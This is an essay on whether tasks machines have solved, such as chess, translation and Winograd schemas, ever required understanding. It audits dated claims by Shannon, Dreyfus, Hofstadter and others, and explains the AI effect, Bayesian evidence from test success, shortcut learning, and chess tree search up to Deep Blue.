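# Did solved AI tasks ever need understanding? An audit of past claims

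## Two ways to read a machine's success

People have long taken certain tasks, such as playing chess or translating a letter, as signs of intelligence in whoever can do them. When a machine does one of these tasks, observers have to decide whether they have learned something about the machine or about the task. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, described this choice in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), before any computer had played a full game. He gave four reasons for starting with chess: its rules and goal are exact, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, its separate squares and moves suit a digital machine, and people generally held that skilful play takes "thinking". He argued that a good chess program would therefore force people "either to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking or to further restrict" what they meant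 by the word.

Shannon hoped that work on chess would lead to machines for harder problems, and his list of possibilities included machines that translate between languages, carry out logical deductions and orchestrate a melody. Each would raise the same choice again. His word "further" also suggests that he thought the narrowing had already begun. Arithmetic would be an obvious example. During the Second World War, "computer" was still a job title for skilled human arithmeticians (Pothos and Widdows, 2025, *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*).

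### The same facts, two conclusions

Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three: the task requires understanding, the machine did the task, and the machine does not understand.

Suppose an observer believes that good chess requires understanding, and then sees a computer beat the world champion. If she keeps that belief, she has to conclude that the computer understands. If she is certain that the computer understands nothing, she has to conclude that good chess never required understanding. Both arguments are valid and start from the same result, so more match results will not decide between them. Separate evidence would help, either about the machine (does it show understanding in other ways?) or about the task (what does doing it well involve?).

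A necessity claim is the claim that nobody and nothing can do a task without understanding, or without general intelligence. A dispensability claim is the claim that something can, whether someone makes it before or after a machine succeeds. One machine that plays good chess without understanding would prove the dispensability claim for chess, but it would leave open how people play. In 1971, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson wrote that AI aims at machines for tasks "normally requiring human intelligence" (reproduced in a University at Buffalo list of definitions). With the word "normally", he allowed for a machine that does such a task some other way.

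Another way to restore consistency is to deny that the machine did the task. This is hard with chess, where a win is unambiguous, but it is often the best reply with language. A program can pass a reading test without doing the reading if some quirk in how the test's writers phrased the items lets it pick the right answers.

Sometimes the restricting answer is plainly correct. Pothos and Widdows retell the story of the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s, in which researchers compared ways of indexing documents for retrieval. Expert librarians had done this work since the 1800s, but automatic indexes that used only the words in each document did better. The result dismayed the experimenters, to whom it seemed to offend "every canon" of their training. A later refinement gives each word a weight that rises with how often it occurs in the document and falls with how many other documents contain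 it. Nobody supposes that a table of such weights understands the documents, and it cannot answer questions about them. The librarians were therefore wrong to think that good indexing requires understanding.

### Understanding and consciousness

That verdict on indexing was easy because we could check it by asking the system about the document and looking at its answers. The kind of understanding we can check this way is a group of abilities. Someone who understands a subject can answer varied questions about it, cope when the details of a case change, and apply the knowledge to new tasks.

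Many authors also mean conscious experience by the word, and many historical disputes mix the two senses. In *The AI effect today*, Krašovec (2025) quotes the critic Meredith Broussard, who denies that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is intelligent, on the ground that "it has no consciousness". Krašovec objects that this does not follow, and he is right, at least if intelligence means being able to do things. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, has sustained the same confusion for decades. Pothos and Widdows, who are careful elsewhere, list invention, inference, self-awareness and embodiment as the elements of intelligence. A test can measure invention and inference, but it is much less clear what test would measure self-awareness.

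If understanding means conscious experience, and machines have none, then no task a machine ever does needs understanding, whether it is indexing, chess or mathematical proof. That may be true, but we would learn nothing about chess in particular from it, and no machine's performance could count against it. Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) usefully separates the metaphysical question of what it would be for an AI to have intelligence from the epistemological question of how we could establish that it does. Old forecasts and test results can help with the epistemological question but are of little use for the metaphysical one.

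### The AI effect

Researchers in the field came to feel that the public always responded to a machine's success by restricting what counts as thinking. McCorduck (1979), in *Machines Who Think*, an early history of AI, observed that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". McCorduck's own answer was that programs do not think if thinking can only happen inside a human skull, but do if it means making difficult judgments, choosing among plausible alternatives and acting on the choice.

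Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) described how a solved problem no longer counted as AI once it became a useful product, such as a handwriting reader. The article gave the current term for this, the AI effect, and quoted the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks: "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical."

The best-known version is Tesler's theorem, named after the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Douglas Hofstadter printed it in 1979 as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". In *CV*, a page on his website, Tesler says his actual words, around 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was describing other people's reasoning. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

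Hofstadter's version is about which work is called AI research, and that does change. *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore* (O'Toole, 2024), which traces the saying's many variants back to 1971, gives the example of programs for symbolic algebra and calculus. They began as AI research, and once they worked well, people reclassified them as algorithm design. This relabeling implies nothing about whether algebra takes understanding. Tesler's own version, the one that matters here, is about the concept of intelligence. Taken as a definition, it guarantees in advance that no machine is intelligent, so a dispensability claim that rests on it gives no information about the task.

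Krašovec makes the boldest version of this claim: the denial "always comes ex post", and nobody calls a task unintelligent before a machine does it. He argues that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so they cannot grant a machine intelligence without seeming to grant it awareness too, and they avoid this by denying it both. His main example is Go. Before 2016, writers described it as a game of creative intuition; afterwards, critics grouped it with chess as a narrow puzzle. But he cites different people for the two views, so he shows that published opinion changed without showing that any one person changed their standard for intelligence. A critic who never thought Go required intuition had nothing to retract. And if even one person said that a task didn't need intelligence before a machine had done it, "always" is false.

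Some critics do not retreat when a machine succeeds, because their position never depended on particular tasks. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* starts from Ada Lovelace's remark that a computing engine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. The essay emphasizes "whatever" and argues that computers will keep producing feats that look like thought, because people keep finding out how to instruct them, but that none of it will be thinking. This position is consistent, but it describes systems that learn from examples less naturally than systems whose instructions people wrote.

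Turing expected the opposite of the AI effect. In 1950 he predicted that within fifty years people would have no qualms about calling what computers do "thinking", according to *The Trouble with the Turing Test* in The New Atlantis.

### When a changed standard is a better one

Pothos and Widdows give two possible reasons why people change their tests for intelligence once machines pass them. People may be rigging the tests to go on feeling superior, or they may be revising them because they have learned more about what intelligence is. Their best argument for the second, more charitable reading compares a person with a calculator. A person with a great gift for arithmetic may well strike others as intelligent, but a calculator does not, though it is far better at arithmetic. They explain the difference by generality, since intelligence implies that an ability adapts and transfers. In their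 view, this is also why people hesitate to call IBM's chess computer Deep Blue intelligent, more because it only plays chess than because it relies on brute force.

This seems right as far as it goes. In people, skill at chess tends to come with other abilities, so it is some evidence of general intelligence, meaning competence across many unrelated tasks, including ones the person never trained for. A machine built for chess can have the skill without the other abilities. An observer who learns this from the machine and stops treating chess as a sign of general intelligence has corrected a mistake. But anyone who had declared that no machine could play master chess without general intelligence was still wrong.

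Mihai Nadin, a scholar of computing, also defends a stricter standard, but on other grounds. In *Knowledge vs. intelligence amid the hype and hysteria over AI*, Nadin (2023) classes AI's accomplishments as high-performance data processing. In a journal article from the same year, *Intelligence at any price?*, he proposes judging machine intelligence by the means it uses, comparing it with natural intelligence by the energy and amount of data each requires. In *Can machines think efficiently?*, Winchell (2025) proposes a similar change to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text alone. Since AI systems already pass the original test, he would also count the energy they use to answer.

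Pothos and Widdows reject this. They think neither how a system produces intelligent behaviour nor how efficiently it does so should matter. An energy budget is a standard that a machine can either meet or miss, but it doesn't test understanding. A translation system that uses a lot of electricity may still be able to answer questions about the text it translated.

*Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay by the blogger gus1365199, uses a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos to judge when a critic's revision of a standard is fair. Astronomers who saw Uranus stray from its predicted path proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune. Ptolemy's followers kept adding circles to their model of the heavens to fit each new observation, and predicted nothing new. By analogy, a critic who revises a standard fairly describes what the next success would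 look like and builds a test for it. A critic who responds to each success only by denying that it counts is protecting a conclusion.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) take the side of Shannon's choice that admits machine thinking, and apply it to today's AI. By Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, they rank the evidence in tiers, from adequate conversation through expert problem-solving to revolutionary discoveries, and held in February 2026 that the leading systems had reached the first two. They also dismiss as dogma hypotheses that "retreat before each new success". Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that success on benchmarks does not by itself entail general intelligence. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers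 use to compare systems. Marcus's logic is right, because a score supports a claim about general intelligence only if the test requires general intelligence, and the claim that it does needs its own evidence.

In the strongest such claims, computer scientists call a task AI-complete, meaning that no machine could do it without general intelligence. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete, which describes a family of mathematical problems so closely linked that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Translation and computer vision were popular candidates. The analogy is loose, because NP-completeness rests on proofs and most AI tasks lack even a formal definition. But claims of AI-completeness can still be tested, because if a machine translates as well as skilled people and can do little else, translation was not AI-complete.

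The linguist Emily Bender (2026) warns against assuming that one flexible system is behind all the successes. She says the systems that fold proteins, play chess, translate and chat are separate and purpose-built. That is clearly true of chess engines, but less true of translation and conversation, which a single system can now do.

### Five tasks with dated claims

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* opens with a friend's suggestion that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, maybe even superhuman. He may well be right, but it's too late to survey people in 1995, so the next best evidence is what they wrote at the time. Five tasks have dated claims from both before and after a machine succeeded at them: chess, Go, translation, Winograd schemas and image captioning.

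Match results give chess and Go an indisputable measure of success. Translation has a much longer history of partial success, and it is harder to establish that a machine translates as well as a skilled translator than that it has won a game. Winograd schemas are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big. What is too big?" Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed them in 2012 as a test of common sense, so the necessity claim came with the test. Captioning requires a sentence that describes a picture. All these tasks are conspicuous and attract confident statements, so a count of the errors would not show how often people misjudge tasks in general.

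The machines differ as much as the tasks do. Deep Blue searched through possible moves and scored positions by criteria that its makers had largely chosen. Most of the later systems are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function made up of layers of simple units, and its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, often billions. Training sets those numbers. A computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, so it can assign a probability to any sentence.

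## How a remark about understanding becomes a claim that can be checked

People often make claims about understanding in passing and seldom say what would prove them wrong. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) sorted intelligent activities into a table and named a suitable procedure for each. For word-by-word translation he put "mechanical dictionary", and for translating a natural language he put "understanding in context of use". So he held that proper translation requires understanding and crude translation does not. But he didn't specify how good a proper translation has to be or what a machine would have to do to show understanding, and we need to know both to decide whether he was right.

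An audit of such a claim takes six steps:

1. Find the original wording and its date.
2. Sort the claim as a necessity claim or a dispensability claim. Some remarks, like Dreyfus's on translation, contain one of each.
3. Establish what "solved" meant at the time, such as winning a match, reaching a test score or doing the job as well as skilled people.
4. Extract the part that could turn out to be false.
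5. Compare that part with the later evidence.
6. Give a verdict: aged well, aged well in part, aged badly or not checkable.

"Aged well in part" applies to remarks that make several claims, only some of which held up. "Not checkable" applies to claims that no result could have contradicted, and to claims that could be settled by evidence nobody has gathered.

The third step matters because most tasks can be done more or less well. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a hostile memo from MIT's AI group, Seymour Papert (1968) complained that asking "can computers play chess, yes or no?" nearly begs the question. Some computers play chess to some degree, so a forecast about them must specify a level of play.

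The fifth step is harder than it looks. As with chess, a machine's success refutes the forecast that no machine will do the task well, but it doesn't by itself refute the claim that the task requires understanding. People usually reached the forecast by combining that claim with a second premise, that machines cannot understand.

### Extracting the part that could be false

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) is a good precedent for this kind of audit. It examines five well-known cases, including Dreyfus's paper, and counts every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including claims that something is impossible. The falsifiable part is often hard to find. In 1961, for example, the philosopher John Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognize the truth of its own Gödel sentence,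 a statement constructed so that the machine's own rules cannot prove it. This conclusion does not rule out any behavior that someone could observe in a machine. Armstrong and his co-authors extracted a weaker forecast from the intuition behind it: "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs".

Some arguments contain very little that can be checked. Bruce Edmonds used a mathematical result to argue that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a program could still outperform every human in every situation a human will ever meet. They also drew forecasts from Searle's Chinese room, even though Searle assumes from the start that the machine performs perfectly.

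This method gives the auditor a lot of freedom, which is easy to abuse. Armstrong and colleagues recall Schopenhauer's satirical advice to win arguments by stretching your opponent's claim as far as possible and shrinking your own. They recommend looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version of a claim, and accept that its author may disown that version.

A quarrel about chess shows how turning a remark into a checkable claim goes wrong. Dreyfus had written, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". While a follow-up article of his was in press, he played a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT and lost. A computing newsletter then printed the game with his remark as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. Papert, who had arranged the game, asked whether the remark was a mere statement of fact or one "with an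 intention and a significance".

Dreyfus was right about the sentence itself, which is in the present tense. It ends with the remark that the world championship was only two years away, a jibe at the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be champion within ten years. But Papert was right that the paper also contains real forecasts. The one to audit is the summary's claim that significant developments in two of four areas of intelligent activity, one of which includes chess, "must await computers of an entirely different sort".

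### Hindsight and famous failures

Outcomes seem obvious in hindsight, and people misremember their own forecasts as better than they were, so Armstrong and colleagues go only by what the author wrote at the time. In their case study of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, nine volunteers assessed the forecasts for 2009 that he had published in 1999, and 42% of their assessments were true or weakly true. Kurzweil scored much higher in reviews he commissioned himself, with 102 out of 108 in one count and 127 out of 147 in another.

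A forecast can also be reasonable and wrong. In 1955 the organizers of the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, proposed to make a significant advance in one summer on getting machines to use language, form abstractions or solve problems. Armstrong and colleagues judge that this was plausible at the time. Computers were already doing mathematics that had previously required highly skilled people, and nobody had good reason to think that parsing an English sentence would be harder.

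Quoting only famous failures can also bias an audit, because a selective choice of quotations can make either the enthusiasts or the sceptics look foolish. Simon's chess forecast is famous for being too optimistic, and Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 forecast for being too pessimistic. The best protection is to look for people on both sides of each task, especially those who turned out to be right. Armstrong and his co-authors chose their five cases for their prominence, but to study predictions of when AI would arrive, they also used a collection of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012. Of these, 95 gave a timeline, and the experts' dates were about as scattered as everyone else's.

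### What Dreyfus claimed

Dreyfus argued that people process information in ways that a digital computer cannot. His chess example was a player's spoken commentary, which begins with the player noticing that an enemy rook is undefended and only then goes through possible moves. Simon and his colleagues had themselves estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before moving. Dreyfus concluded from this that the player could not have found the rook by checking the pieces one after another. He called the noticing "zeroing in" and going through the moves "counting out". He thought zeroing in depends on "fringe consciousness", a marginal awareness of the whole board that makes some part of it look promising. He argued that computers can only count out, and that in chess the number of continuations grows too fast for counting out to work.

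Dreyfus argued that the meaning of a word depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings depend on their own contexts. A machine that works only with unambiguous items has to settle the meaning of every word before it can settle the meaning of any word, which is circular. People avoid this problem by leaving meanings as vague as the occasion allows. Dreyfus called this ambiguity tolerance, and held that the digital computer lacks it "by definition".

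From this he inferred which tasks could be programmed. He thought computers were suited to rote association and simple formal problems, such as checkers. He called everyday activity without fixed rules, including translation, riddles and the recognition of varied or distorted patterns, "totally intractable". He considered chess, Go and the harder kinds of mathematical proof "amenable to only a small extent". He concluded that "the boundary is near" and that, in the long run, only non-digital machines might get past it.

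### The 2014 verdict, rechecked

Armstrong and colleagues called Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient" for 1965 and held that he was often right for the right reasons, though he was an outsider contradicting the experts. They thought his main error was pushing his predictions to extremes. By 2014 digital computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages at least understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They still compared him favourably with the Dartmouth group, whose tasks, they wrote, "haven't been successfully completed even today".

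That last judgment is out of date. Machines now use language and solve many problems that only humans could solve then. In the course slides *Alchemy and AI* (May 2024), Wollowski revisited the four fields in which Dreyfus had seen stagnation and judged that neural networks outperformed humans in all of them except problem solving. AI has since improved at problem solving too. AI systems can now solve research-level mathematics problems, as Nguyen notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), though they can still get trivial arithmetic wrong.

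Taken one at a time, Dreyfus's claims come out like this:

| Claim in 1965 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Simon's forecasts for 1967 are far from coming true | No computer was chess champion in 1967 | Aged well |
| Digital computers can manage chess and Go to only a small extent | Programs beat the world chess champion in 1997 and Lee Sedol at Go in 2016 | Aged badly |
| Digital computers can manage harder proofs to only a small extent | By 2026 AI systems could solve research-level mathematics problems | Aged badly |
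| Digital computers cannot translate natural language | By 2014 they translated most passages understandably | Aged badly |

Part of the paper has held up, but less of it than seemed to in 2014. Dreyfus was right about the programs of his day and about how soon they would improve, but he was wrong about the limit, which was his main thesis.

Dreyfus's reasons largely held for his short-term forecast, since the programs of 1965 did fail because of ambiguity and the sheer number of chess moves. But those reasons could not support his long-term forecast. In 1968 Papert objected that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm would work, and that he never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert also answered the argument from ambiguity by noting that a symbol can be definite to the machine while the quantity it stands for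 remains open. A language model, which runs on digital hardware, computes with long lists of numbers that can represent a meaning as half settled, and it can refine that meaning step by step.

Dreyfus repeatedly wrote "digital" and built his argument on it, so his claim should be judged as one about digital computers. In his defence, he quoted Shannon's hunch that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer in which "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions". That is a fair description of a neural network, and if Dreyfus had said that hand-written rules would never be enough for translation, his claim would look very good today. But replacing "digital" with "rule-based" now would be the kind of repair that the rule about original wording is meant to prevent.

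The Dartmouth proposal was wrong about the timing by decades, but right that machines could do such things. It also included the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The later successes do not confirm this, because engineers trained networks on examples without first describing the abilities they wanted. The contrast between a failed proposal and a vindicated critic, which seemed stark in 2014, has therefore mostly disappeared.

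Dreyfus's claims about what a task requires are a separate matter. Deep Blue's victory counts against his claim that good chess needs a global intuition, because the program won by searching through a huge number of possible moves. Whether translation needs understanding is still open, because the answer depends on what the translating systems can do besides translate.

### How much a success proves

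Probability theory gives a way to state how strongly a success supports the conclusion that a system understands. The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Bayes' rule then gives:

posterior odds of understanding = prior odds × P(success | understanding) / P(success | no understanding)

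The prior odds are the odds that the system understands before the test, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. P(success | understanding) is the probability that the system succeeds if it understands, and the other term is the probability that it succeeds if it doesn't. Their ratio measures how strongly success on the task counts as evidence of understanding.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer gives a system a 0.2 probability of understanding stories. She thinks it would pass a certain reading test with probability 0.9 if it understood them and 0.05 if it did not. The system passes. Because a pass is 18 times as likely if the system understands stories, the odds that it does rise from 0.25 to 4.5, which is a probability of about 0.82.

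Then somebody finds a shortcut for passing the test, such as picking the answer that shares the most words with the question. The observer now thinks a system without understanding would pass with probability 0.8. The ratio drops to 1.125, and the probability of understanding is only about 0.22.

That is almost exactly where she started. The discovery removes the test's value as evidence for understanding without providing evidence against it. Some systems that pass may use the shortcut and others may understand the stories, but we can no longer tell which are which from their scores. People who say "so it never needed understanding" are right about the test, but they would need more evidence to claim that no system that passes it understands.

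The formula also shows how extreme a necessity claim is. A strict necessity claim sets P(success | no understanding) to zero, so a single success proves understanding, however doubtful the observer was beforehand (unless she had ruled it out entirely). Few people who make necessity claims accept this when a machine succeeds. Most raise P(success | no understanding) afterwards, which is legitimate if they can identify the shortcut that made success possible without understanding, but raising it only because a machine has passed is an example of the AI effect.

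A better test can restore the evidence. Suppose a researcher rewrites the questions so that word overlap points to wrong answers, and the observer now expects a pass with probability 0.8 from a system that understands and 0.1 from one that doesn't. If the system passes, the probability of understanding climbs from 0.22 to about 0.69. If it fails, the probability drops to about 0.06. (These numbers are invented too, and they treat understanding as all or nothing, when it usually comes in degrees. It helps to ask about one ability at a time.)

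### Shortcuts

The easier method in that example relies on a shortcut, a regularity in the test items that yields right answers without the ability the test was meant to measure. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to understand human language until a careful examination revealed that he was relying on his questioners' subtle facial expressions. When he couldn't see a face, he couldn't answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the problem in machine learning, uses his name for the same behaviour in trained systems. Hans was impressively good at reading faces, but his audience had credited him with understanding language.

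In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Robert Geirhos and colleagues likewise begin with biological brains before they turn to artificial networks, and discuss the problem in computer vision, language processing and systems that learn by acting. Nguyen cites a well-known example from vision in which image classifiers recognize a cow much more readily on grass than on a beach. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a network can reduce its error by detecting grass, because nothing in the training specifies that the label refers to the animal.

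### Four checks

Nguyen argues that a high score indicates a wider ability only if the system did not train on the test items and did learn the concepts the test was about. Four kinds of check can give evidence about whether a system meets these conditions.

The most direct test is transfer to other tasks. If a program translates a letter about a cancelled wedding, a tester can ask it who might want their present back. A system that understands the letter should be able to answer, while a table of matching phrases should not. The second task has to be new to the system, though, and a system trained on a vast amount of text may have learned it separately. Failure is also ambiguous, because a system can understand a chess position and have no means of talking about it.

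A changed-input test alters the items so that a known shortcut fails but the intended ability still works. Hiding the questioner's face from Hans did this, and so does showing an image classifier photographs of cows on beaches. People should take the changed test too, because if their scores fall as much as the machine's, the change may have just made the items harder. A pass rules out only the shortcut the tester thought of.

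In a partial-input test, the tester removes information that the task should need and checks whether the system still succeeds. A system that answers questions about a story without seeing it is getting its answers from somewhere else. For Hans, the equivalent would be a questioner who thinks of a question but never asks it. Success here is mainly evidence about the test, because it shows that the items leak their answers. A system that can exploit the leak may still read the story when it has one.

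These three checks test only behaviour. That is enough for people who define understanding by what a system can do, but Nguyen notes that others define it by how a system's internal states are organized, or by their connection to perception and action. Probes provide some evidence about the internal states. A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a concept from a network's internal activity, such as whether a square on a game board is occupied. If the probe is accurate on new positions, the information is present in the network.

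A probe can mislead in two ways. If it is too powerful, it may compute the concept from simpler information in the network's activity, so researchers keep the probe simple and compare its results with those from an untrained network. The network may also carry the information without using it. To test this, researchers alter the network's activity so that the probe reads an occupied square as empty, then check whether its moves change as if the piece were gone.

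## Chess and tree search, 1950 to 1997

The dated claims about chess begin with the people who wrote the first programs. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". In a 1958 paper on chess programs, Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

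That second remark is a hedged necessity claim. It implies that nobody could build such a machine without finding out how people think, so Simon helped design a program meant to imitate a grandmaster's reasoning. Its testable part is the idea that whatever wins at chess will also explain much of the rest of human thought.

By the mid-1970s the best programs played like good amateurs. In *Man and machine*, Eliot Hearst (1977), a psychologist and chess champion, opened his chapter with Simon's forecast and a 1975 remark by Earl Hunt that chess programs were "trivial opponents for master players". Hearst attributed the gap to the programs' lack of concepts. Experiments had shown that strong players recognize a configuration of pieces almost at once as a type of position that calls for a certain type of strategy. Programs instead looked ahead through enormous numbers of moves. Hearst argued that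 programs would never reach the level of the best humans without a general ability to perceive patterns and recognize abstract concepts.

He convinced his friend Douglas Hofstadter, who was then writing *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds, machines and self-reference. Near the end of the book, published in 1979, Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. He answered no, making the strict necessity claim that any program that good would have general intelligence. Some programs might beat anyone at chess, he wrote, but "they will be programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and one of them might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

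Garry Kasparov, the world champion, held a similar view. In 1989 he beat a forerunner of Deep Blue in a two-game match and said that a computer able to beat the champion would also be able to read the best books in the world.

### Who said the opposite in advance?

Claims that chess doesn't require intelligence are harder to find from before 1996. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Hofstadter's forecast had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979. But he wrote this after Deep Blue's first match with Kasparov in 1996, and he added that hindsight might be deceiving him. This audit relies on what people wrote at the time, so it can't credit him with that view.

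Better evidence comes from inside computer chess. Belle, a Bell Labs machine, won the 1980 world computer championship after a playoff. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, called that playoff perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search "more than compensates for an apparent lack of knowledge", and added that AI researchers still did not readily accept this. His claim is about knowledge of chess, not intelligence, so it is similar to a dispensability claim but not quite one. Still, he was saying six years before the decisive match that a program could do without much of what people thought good play required, which weakens Krašovec's assertion that such denials always come afterwards.

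Feng-hsiung Hsu was already testing the idea with a chess machine he had started building as a student at Carnegie Mellon in 1985. In *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, Hsu (1999) recalled that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran about a thousand times faster. He knew very little about chess, and later gave a talk titled *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*.

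### How a program searches

A chess program lists every legal move from the current position, then every reply to each move, then every answer to each reply. The result is a game tree, in which the branches are moves and the points where they meet are positions.

As Shannon explained in 1950, a machine could in principle play chess perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backward. Chess has no chance or hidden information, so every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and this search would determine which. In practice, the search would take too long. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand continuations, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. At one continuation per microsecond, the machine would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

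A real program therefore stops after some number of moves and estimates who stands better, using a formula called an evaluation function. In Shannon's example, a queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each badly placed pawn subtracts half a point, each available legal move adds a tenth, and the score is White's total minus Black's. If White is a knight ahead and two pawns behind, and has ten more legal moves than Black, the score is 3 − 2 + 10 × 0.1, or +2. Such a formula works only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, one side is briefly nine points up, so the program has to follow the captures to their end before scoring the position.

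The program uses minimax to work back from the estimates at the ends of the tree to the move it has to make now. White picks the move with the highest score, assuming that Black will answer with whatever makes the score lowest.

Take a tree with three moves for White and three possible replies to each. Shannon drew one like it, in which the three moves turned out to be worth +1, −7 and −6. The individual scores below are invented to give the same results:

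| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | skipped | skipped | −7 or worse |
| C | +3 | −6 | skipped | −6 or worse |

The program first scores all three of Black's replies to move A. The best one holds White to +1, so A is worth +1. The first reply to move B scores −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or lower, which is worse for White than A, so the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to move C leaves White with more than +1, but the second does not, so the program skips the third. It plays A after scoring six positions instead of nine.

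This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning, after two numbers the program tracks as it searches. Alpha is the best result White can already guarantee, and beta is the best result Black can. The program drops a branch when its result can no longer fall between them. The chosen move is exactly as good as the one full minimax would have found.

How much work this saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it had started with B, it would have had nothing to compare −7 with and would have scored all three replies. With b legal moves at every turn and a search d moves deep (counting each side's moves separately), full minimax scores b^d final positions. When b is 30 and d is 4, that is 810,000. With the best possible ordering and an even d, alpha-beta scores only 2b^(d/2) − 1, which is 1,799. A program with good ordering can therefore search almost twice as deep in the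 same time.

According to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon*, Newell and Simon were among the inventors of alpha-beta, and John McCarthy, Arthur Samuel and Alexander Brudno each arrived at it independently. So Simon helped invent the technique that made unselective search practical, even though he expected chess programs to succeed by searching selectively, as people do.

People choose which moves to consider in a riskier way. They drop a move because it looks bad, without any proof that it can't matter, and they never consider most of the legal moves in a position. Early programs did this too, under the name of forward pruning, and sometimes threw away the best move. According to McCarthy's *AI as Sport* (1997), programmers gave up forward pruning in about 1969, had the computer examine everything, and got better play. The program Cray Blitz also began with a selective search,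 but once its developers had a Cray supercomputer to run it on, they decided that the time saved was not worth the risk and dropped it.

### Deep Blue and its two matches

Hsu's second machine, Deep Thought, reached grandmaster level in 1988, and IBM took over the project the next year. Its successor was Deep Blue, whose 1997 version had 480 chips that Hsu had designed solely for chess. An ordinary parallel computer searched the first levels of the tree and passed deeper positions to the chips. Together they searched about 200 million positions a second.

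Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from people. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin advised the team on how the machine should evaluate positions, and the programmers adjusted the weights in its evaluation function. For the first moves of a game, the machine used an opening book, a table of positions with prepared moves, and didn't need to search.

In February 1996 Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, who recovered to win the match 4–2. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5–2.5, so chess was at first "solved" only in the sense of a narrow win over six games. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan had expected Kasparov to win easily and thought Kasparov had prepared badly. He also thought the date hardly mattered, because defeat was bound to come, whether in 1997 or 2007. Chess programs have since become much stronger than any human player, so the narrowness of that first match win does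 not affect the claims.

### The argument of February 1996

Most of the famous verdicts on Deep Blue date from the week after it lost its match to Kasparov in February 1996. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report carried that month by the Spokesman-Review, collected several. Frederick Friedel, Kasparov's adviser on computers, said the machine showed "elements of strategic understanding" and that you could smell its intelligence. Others changed their opinion of chess because the machine had won one game of the match.

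Hofstadter, the most candid of them, told the reporter, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He concluded that a machine can bypass deep thinking at chess, much as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings, not that Kasparov was a shallow thinker.

This looks like a perfect specimen of the AI effect, but I think "specimen" is unfair to him.

In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter published a forecast that could be proved wrong. He gave it up when the evidence turned against it, and he could name the method that made general intelligence unnecessary for chess. He did so just after Deep Blue lost its 1996 match against Garry Kasparov, fifteen months before the forecast actually failed. In 2014 he told a group of Google engineers that he had been "dead wrong" about chess.

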